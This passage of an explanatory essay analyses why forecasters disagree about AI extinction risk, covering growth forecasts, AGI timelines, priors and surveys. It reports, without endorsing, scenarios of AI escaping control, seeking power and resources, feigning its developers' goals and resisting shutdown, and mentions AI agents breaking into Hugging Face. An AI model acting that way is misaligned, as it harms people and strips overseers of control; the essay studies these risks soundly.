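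A "no" is also ambiguous, because the question would resolve no both if the economy grew at its usual pace until 2070 and if AI killed everyone in, say, 2045, before growth reached 15%. Someone who expects danger early can therefore find such growth reassuring partly because it would show that humanity had survived until then. This matters much less to a skeptic, who considers extinction before 2070 extremely unlikely.

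Among the skeptics, Hank worried that rapid growth could leave the whole world sharing technology created by AI, and so more vulnerable if something went wrong. Flint saw little connection between growth and extinction, because extinction would come from badly misaligned AI whether or not the economy was growing quickly. Flint allowed, though, that rapid growth might be a sign that AI was spreading faster than people could develop controls.

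The disagreement cuts across the groups because rapid growth is evidence of both capable AI and successful control. It is bad news to someone who worried more that AI would become capable, and good news to someone who worried more that control would fail. Either worry can accompany a high or a low overall forecast. Vincent is now 20 percentage points more worried than Stella, and the gap would widen to 59 points if growth reached 15%. If growth never reached 15%, Stella would be more worried than Vincent.

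Among all 22 participants, those who thought rapid growth more likely also tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, with a correlation of 0.72. They didn't necessarily expect growth to cause catastrophe. Stella, for example, gave growth a 52% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance, but saw them largely as alternatives. The correlation fits the concerned group's tendency to expect either a terrible outcome or a great one.

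The answer to this question would matter more to the median concerned participant than the answer to any question for 2030. Its value of information was about 9% of the maximum for that participant and 0.02% for the median skeptic. Two people may therefore agree that AI will transform the economy and still draw opposite conclusions about safety, or no conclusion.

### A stricter definition moves the disagreement

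In 2025, two groups of writers with opposing views on AI tried to set out what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon transforms the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI's effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity or the internet. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini talked to both sides and wrote the first draft of the resulting article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published.

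They first defined "strong AGI", because people's different uses of the term had caused a lot of confusion. They meant systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.

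This definition is much more demanding than the collaboration's. It includes the price advantage that Kim and Xander argued about, and it leaves almost no long tail of tasks for people. Once AI can learn new tasks better than people, workers who lose one job to it can't count on moving to another. The skeptics' main reasons for expecting a long wait after powerful AI would mostly apply to the period before strong AGI.

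The two sides therefore agreed on what strong AGI would bring but disagreed about when it would arrive. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. In the collaboration, both groups expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. Much of the disagreement shifts from AI's effects to its timing when the question is about strong AGI, which is a higher standard than powerful AI.

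The two sides may interpret even the shared definition differently. Narayanan and Kapoor consider strong AGI a property of a system together with its environment. They don't think a company could develop it in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. If a company announced a model that passed every test of human ability but had never worked outside its data center, Kokotajlo might call it strong AGI, while Narayanan might say it still lacked the important part, learning from the real world.

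Both sides thought AI could match or beat human experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they disagreed about how well benchmarks measure real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think they measure it poorly, so they did not take such results to mean that AI could replace software engineers. The other side agreed that there was a gap between benchmark performance and real work but thought it was smaller.

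Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and they were surprised that it found none. The collaboration's search for cruxes had a similar result. But the forecasts they agree on can still be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's agents already contradicted this in 2026 by solving the fluid-flow problem.

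Some of the remaining disagreement is about adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which represents the "AI 2027" side, disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed and that safety concerns could delay its use for decades. It also rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. Ash and Blake had similar arguments with the concerned participants in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why they find it hard to identify a middle ground between the two views.

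### What newer surveys find

The institute surveys a larger panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In April and May 2026, it asked whether, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system had to be commercially available, do better than nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

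The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both gave powerful AI a median probability of 80%. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did, although under a different definition.

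The 2050 date is easy to misread as the year by which the experts gave AGI a 50% chance. They gave an 80% chance that the panel recognizes AGI before 2100, and half of that chance falls by 2050, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Their other answers suggest that their overall probability would reach 50% around 2057. A footnote to the same article describes the threshold as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Doing better than nine out of ten professionals is much easier than doing better than all of them, so readers of the article could form different ideas of what AGI means.

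This time the experts and superforecasters also agreed on the size of AI's effects. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. The superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. But the scale measures importance, not whether the effects are good or bad, so Vincent and Stella could have given identical answers.

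A survey in May and June asked about the danger more directly. The median expert saw a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and a 10% chance if it progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress would raise the risk, because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed that many people. There was no such agreement on direction in answers to the growth question, probably because rapid growth also suggests that people have kept AI under control, while rapid progress in ability does not.

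Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to measure how much disagreement about the economy comes from different expectations of AI progress. They asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

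Even then, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Superforecasters expected 4% and AI experts 5.3%. These groups can picture AI more capable than the collaboration's definition requires and still expect growth far below 15%. Their reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population.

An example shows how to separate beliefs about the chance of rapid AI progress from beliefs about its effects. Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens. Tom gives it a 20% chance and expects 8%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 3.2%. Most of their disagreement is about the effects, because Tom's forecast would fall to 2.2% if he adopted Anna's view of the effects, but only to 2.6% if he adopted her probability of rapid progress.

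Karger and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this idea to the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030. Most of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario made up 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.3%. They conclude that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will become.

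The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The calculation combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of the two would happen counted as disagreement about economic effects. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, a gap nearly as large as the one between moderate and rapid progress. The result also depends on who answered, because people who expected rapid AI progress to bring 30% growth would disagree far more about the economy whenever they disagreed about AI progress.

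Karger and colleagues recognize that two people who choose the rapid scenario may imagine different AI, since one might expect progress to stop just above the threshold and the other might expect it to go far beyond. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written reasons usually showed them departing from the scenario in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it describes.

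Readers can still interpret the same scenario very differently. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a critique of the panel's first report, says the report's slow scenario already describes AGI or something close to it. In its 2026 survey, the institute summarized the slow scenario as a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant. If respondents differed this much, two people could both give "slow progress" a 40% chance while one meant near-human AI by 2030 and the other meant a capable assistant.

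## Disagreement about evidence and whom to trust

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many arguments in the collaboration were only partly about AI, because the two groups also disagreed about how to forecast an event with no precedent. The researchers did not measure this second disagreement directly, so most of the evidence comes from what participants wrote and said. A few forecasts also show whose opinions would sway the participants.

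### Two starting points

The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake, a skeptic, told Wesley, a concerned participant, that reality usually overwhelms theory unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. Elsewhere, Blake gave the example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000.

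Concerned participants were more likely to start from the extinction of large mammals on most continents as humans spread around the world. On this view, people are in serious danger once AI is much more capable than they are, even if nobody can say exactly how they would die.

Forecasts depend heavily on their starting point. Modern humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. A common rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened is to divide one by the number of trials plus two. Treating each century as a trial gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction per century, which is not far below the skeptics' final median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe. But none of those centuries included AI smarter than people, so the concerned group thought they were a poor guide to this one.

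Some of the forecasts fit this contrast. One ten-minute question was about a language model that would never describe violence, whatever anyone typed, with "robust theoretical reasoning" to show that it wouldn't. If somebody built one by 2030, the concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe would be 8%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. Several concerned participants said the theoretical reasoning was what mattered, because it would mean researchers had come to understand these models much better.

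The groups disagree partly about which past events resemble the arrival of advanced AI, so "theory against past rates" is too simple a description. The extinction of large mammals gives a past rate too, and one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often non-human species died out once humans appeared. The groups also disagreed about which past events are relevant to regulation. Skeptics argued that governments usually regulate dangerous things well, and a moderator suggested self-driving cars as an example of officials slowing a technology down. Riley, a concerned participant, pointed to the spread of nuclear weapons and the weak response to climate change, and asked whether anyone really thought the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was only 0.1%.

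### Does extinction or survival need the long chain?

Teshi, another concerned participant, described how the two sides build their forecasts. Skeptics tend to list everything that would have to happen for humanity to die out, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. Teshi called this "default-success", because people survive if any step fails. Concerned participants tend to list everything that would have to happen for humanity to survive, which Teshi called "default-failure". Three skeptics named the long chain of steps to extinction as their main disagreement with the other group.

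Suppose Anna lists four steps needed for AI to cause human extinction, Tom lists four needed for humanity to survive, and both give each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Anna thinks somebody must build AI far more capable than people, its goals must conflict with human survival, it must escape control, and it must kill everyone. Tom thinks researchers must learn to control such AI, every developer must use their method, the method must keep working as AI improves, and everyone must refrain from deliberately turning AI against humanity.

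| | Anna: four steps to extinction | Tom: four steps to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all four happen | 6% | 6% |
| Chance of extinction | 6% | 94% |
| Chance of survival | 94% | 6% |

Anna and Tom can't choose between their lists by multiplying. They would have to ask what happens when one thing goes wrong. For example, if a single developer ignores the safety method, that company's AI might kill everyone, or governments and other AI systems might stop it. Anna's list makes more sense if there are several barriers and any one of them is enough, while Tom's makes more sense if there is no other barrier. A better definition of extinction would not answer this question, because it is about how the world works.

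Either list can also mislead if the steps depend on each other. For example, AI far more capable than people might easily escape control and find a way to kill them. If Anna's first step has a 50% chance but makes each of the others 95% likely, her estimate for extinction is 43%. Tom's list has the same weakness, because every developer might want to use a very good method of control. With the same numbers, his estimate for survival would rise to 43%.

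Both lists could be right about different stages. Tom's applies only if somebody builds the dangerous AI. Anna could accept his 94% chance of extinction in that case and still forecast a 4.7% chance of extinction by 2100, if she thought such AI had only a 5% chance of existing in time.

Wesley tried to find out whether Blake doubted that such powerful AI would arrive this century or expected people to be fine if it did. Blake didn't rule out either, and suspected that safeguards would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley could not see how this fitted with a forecast of one in a thousand. It fits only if something else in the chain is very unlikely. If Blake gave dangerous AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and safeguards a 50% chance of failing, the remaining steps would need a combined chance of 1%.

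The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a huge number of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. Wesley then asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" Most random arrangements of the universe's atoms contain no living people, so Wesley did not see why unpredictable futures should mostly turn out well. But the future was also unpredictable in 1900, so the same argument would have given people then a reason to expect disaster, and humanity survived the century. Blake's argument also has a gap, because none of the surprises humanity has survived involved anything more intelligent than humans.

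Teshi's description does not fit every concerned participant. Wesley attributed 95% of the danger to two unsolved problems: how to supervise AI whose work people can't easily check, and how to prevent AI from only pretending to share its developers' goals. Wesley still gave humanity about an even chance if researchers solved neither, and so did not think a long list of things must all go right.

### When both sides call the other's claim extraordinary

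According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Skeptics find it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone after humanity has lasted so long, while concerned participants find it extraordinary that humanity would keep surviving alongside AI smarter than people.

This could be a verbal dispute about "extraordinary", so the method of elimination should help. Without the word, Anna and Tom have to say how likely they thought extinction was before looking at the evidence about AI (their prior probability) and how strongly that evidence points to extinction.

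Suppose Anna puts the probability of human extinction at 0.1% and Tom puts it at 20%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if humanity is heading for extinction as if it isn't. Anna's odds go from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 100, so her forecast rises to about 1%. Tom's odds go from 1 to 4 to 10 to 4, so his rises to about 71%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, yet the gap between their forecasts grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To reach 50%, Anna would need evidence 999 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, while Tom would need evidence only four times as likely. They can mean the same thing by "extraordinary evidence" and still need different amounts of it, because their priors differ.

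Removing the word also shows that the two claims can both be true. The skeptics' claim is about whether AI will kill everyone, while the concerned group's is about what would happen if AI smarter than people existed. Someone who expects such AI only after 2100 can think that extinction this century is very unlikely and that humanity's long-term survival alongside smarter AI is unlikely too. Some of the apparent conflict would disappear if both sides said which situation they meant.

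Wesley tried to do this with a thought experiment in which aliens far more intelligent than people arrive on Earth, breathe carbon dioxide and find oxygen poisonous. If Blake expected humanity to survive their arrival, the two disagreed about how hard people are to kill. If Blake would be terrified, they disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens. Blake agreed with the reasoning but did not choose between the two answers.

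Wesley also denied having started from a high prior, and agreed that only something really extraordinary could knock humanity off track, but thought there was already evidence of such a thing, the development of AI that could be to people what people are to chimpanzees. Earlier in the call, Blake had said that predicting extinction by 2100 was like aiming at a tiny dot in geological time, and found it suspicious that the period was about as long as a human life. So these two disagreed at least partly about how to read the evidence on AI, and different priors may not explain all of their disagreement.

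### Would AI want to kill everyone?

The word "want" causes similar trouble. Gus, a skeptic, thought a sentient AI could have any number of aims, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%. Flint, another skeptic, asked why AI would bother to kill people if they were irrelevant to it. Blake made the same point by noting that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to exterminate them worldwide. Skeptics also argued that violence and deception have drawbacks for whoever uses them. Ash noted that predators choose their attacks carefully because fighting is risky and uses energy, and Dean thought an AI that put effort into deceiving people would perform worse than an honest one.

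The concerned group's main reply was that AI doesn't need to hate people to harm them. Xander thought an expanding AI would need the Earth's resources most at the beginning, when it had no others, and so would have little reason to leave people in control of those resources. Vincent thought even an AI that only wanted to add money to a bank account might find people useful at first and later stop providing for them.

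Stella, also in the concerned group, questioned the hope that AI would learn human values from human writing. A person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like the animal. Similarly, an AI trained on human behavior might imitate people well in familiar situations without sharing their motives, and then act quite differently in a new one.

In the survey on long-term outcomes, the groups' medians were 300-fold apart even for extinction that AI causes without anyone intending it. Ike, a skeptic, accepted that AI might kill people this way, just as humans have wiped out many species without meaning to. The cockroach argument therefore addresses only part of the concerned group's case.

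AI's goals may not be the main issue for some people. Gus's final forecast of existential catastrophe was 0.5%, and Gus gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction. If Gus became certain that it would, the forecast would rise to about 3.3% at most, still far below the concerned group's median of 20%. Most of Gus's doubt must be about whether such an AI will exist in time and succeed.

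One forum debate about AI's goals did include a dispute over a word. Eve, a skeptic, posted an argument by Andrei Plakhov of the technology company Yandex about a well-known thought experiment in which an AI running a paper-clip factory destroys humanity to make as many clips as possible. Plakhov wrote that engineers would instead ask for a lot of clips within a limited time and budget, with the reward leveling off as production grew. Engineers use such limits, which they call a form of regularization, to discourage extreme solutions. The AI might still steal, evade taxes or injure workers, but it would gain nothing by taking over the world.

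Wesley replied with a theoretical paper on why AI systems might seek power. Eve objected that the paper never mentioned regularization. That part of the dispute was about a label, and Wesley dealt with it by answering that the paper's results covered a wide class of systems, including those whose rewards level off, whatever people called the limits.

Wesley and Eve both accepted that a badly instructed AI might break the law and hurt people, but a larger disagreement remained. Wesley thought the same kind of reasoning in a much more powerful system could leave people with very little control, as happened to other human species when ours appeared. Eve thought the examples showed AI taking shortcuts that made it work less well, a far less serious problem than destroying the world. In 2023, three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Dean complained that a second paper Wesley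 had posted, on possible problems with advanced AI, gave no evidence of actual behavior.

Another exchange moved from AI's motives to its resources, which the participants could try to estimate, though they did not agree on a forecast. Flint had argued that extinction would require AI to think people were worth "maximum persistent effort to extinguish". Pascal, a concerned participant, asked whether Flint would think differently if AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire, a skeptic who had compared people to ants, also thought it might matter. Pascal then suggested that the key question was how much power AI would control. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be about 66 times as large, and Pascal still doubted that AI could kill everyone with so small a share of its resources. At 30% a year, the economy would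 be about 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought it fairly likely that AI could.

### Whose change of mind would count?

The institute also asked participants how they would react if certain people changed their views by 2030. One question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had halved. The table compares it with two similar questions. The two groups' median probabilities of existential catastrophe were about 25% and 0.1% before any of these events.

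| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group say most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a solution in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

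Of the questions for 2030, the one about alignment researchers was the most informative for the concerned group, but it gave the median skeptic no information. Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, a change in their views wouldn't be a reason to follow them. Six or seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts at all (Rosenberg and colleagues give both figures).

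By the study's measure, this was also the question most likely to widen the gap between the groups. A yes would bring the concerned group much closer to the skeptics, but a no, which would widen the gap, is more likely. In the middle pair for this question, Riley's forecast was 30% and would fall to 15% after a yes or rise to about 34% after a no, while Claire's was almost zero and would stay there. The compromise between the chances they gave a yes is only about 5%, which makes the expected gap about 33 points. If Riley's own 20% chance of a yes is right, the expected gap stays at 30.

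The skeptics' lack of reaction is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks. The question was about experts moving toward what skeptics already believed, so skeptics had much less room than the concerned group to show that they trusted the other side. A skeptic at 0.1% who trusted the researchers completely might halve their own forecast too, but only to 0.05%. If this skeptic put the chance of a yes at the median of 3%, the question would be worth about 0.06% of the maximum value of information. The concerned group's figure for the superforecaster question was 0.43%.

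The superforecaster question also measures more than trust, because most of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves and so were partly predicting whether people like them would become more worried. Even if the median superforecaster reached 5%, the median skeptic would go only to 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues use the question about a theoretical solution to show that the concerned group gives more weight to theory and alignment experts. They write that a solution would not change the skeptics' predictions at all. The skeptics' median would stay the same, but according to an appendix to the same study, seven of ten skeptics would become less worried. The changes seem to have been small, but most skeptics did not treat the theory as irrelevant.

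If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the more likely explanation for participants' answers, though they can't rule out that participants would simply defer to their social group.

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same priors cannot disagree if they have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final probabilities. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about how groups should act when their members judge a risk differently, describes this result and notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic. In the collaboration, participants could read each other's forecasts,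 but the groups seem to have had different priors and certainly doubted each other's reasoning.

Philosophers sometimes call a disagreement "deep" when the parties share no standard for what counts as good evidence. The dispute between the groups is only partly like this, since most skeptics said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would worry them more, and most concerned participants would be reassured if none appeared. Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that if the dispute were only about facts, people would change their minds on learning new ones. But they acknowledge that the discussions provided little new evidence about AI, so the persistence of the disagreement is not strong evidence that it is deep.

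### Knowledge, personality and motives

Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why the groups reason differently. They suggest some combination of knowledge about AI, professional training, personality, social incentives and other factors, but their study cannot separate these.

The researchers noticed that the skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the institute had chosen the skeptics from people who had taken part in a months-long tournament and impressed others with their work. Such people were probably unusually conscientious, whatever they thought about AI.

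Social ties could also matter. Blake thought the concerned group spent too much time among people with similar views, working through frightening scenarios. But James, another skeptic, pointed out that each side may be responding sensibly to the other. James's forecast was low partly because safety researchers were worried enough to work on the problem, and James suspected that their forecasts were high partly because people like James were not worried.

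Karger and colleagues found some evidence in the tournament that people look for support for what they already believe. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an alignment researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, says this habit seems to have several causes, including motivated reasoning (believing what one would like to be true) and differing priors. The essay calls some of these causes partly rational. If Anna thinks extinction is very unlikely, it is sensible for her to check an argument for it more carefully than Tom does. She will then find more of its flaws than he will, and they may end up disagreeing more, even though neither was dishonest.

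Motives do not show who is right, because someone with a personal stake in the answer can still have the better forecast. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that scholars in other adversarial collaborations who kept their beliefs said they had strong evidence for their original hypothesis. People on both sides of the AI dispute could also say they have strong evidence.

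A larger survey found a link with knowledge. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. Those in the other saw future AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the safety ideas. For instance, 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

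Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. The skeptics in the collaboration studied the arguments for weeks and their median forecast hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that ignorance explains most of the dispute. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

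Field's results also suggest that experts disagree more about control than about AI's motives. On a five-point agreement scale, safety researchers and academics gave similar average ratings to the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI (3.71 and 3.35). They differed much more on whether we can always turn off AI that behaves badly (1.29 and 2.93). The decimals suggest that only seven safety researchers answered, so these averages are rough.

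Some of the survey answers show how easily wording can make people seem more divided than they are. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Like the collaboration's worried skeptics, these respondents could appear on either side of the debate, depending on which statement someone quoted.

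Past accuracy gives an outsider little help in deciding which group to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk in the tournament. An outsider could also combine everyone's forecasts. On the tournament's short-run questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. In the collaboration, though, the highest final forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 forecasts would fall between the groups, at 2.2%. Inviting two more people from either side would have moved the median into that side's range.

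Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the groups would also differ this way on other subjects, and whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse. The institute could give both groups questions from other fields that will be answered within a few years, and choose ones where a theoretical argument and past rates support different forecasts. If the concerned participants again followed the argument and the skeptics followed the past rates, the difference would not be specific to AI, and the answers would show which approach had worked better on those questions.
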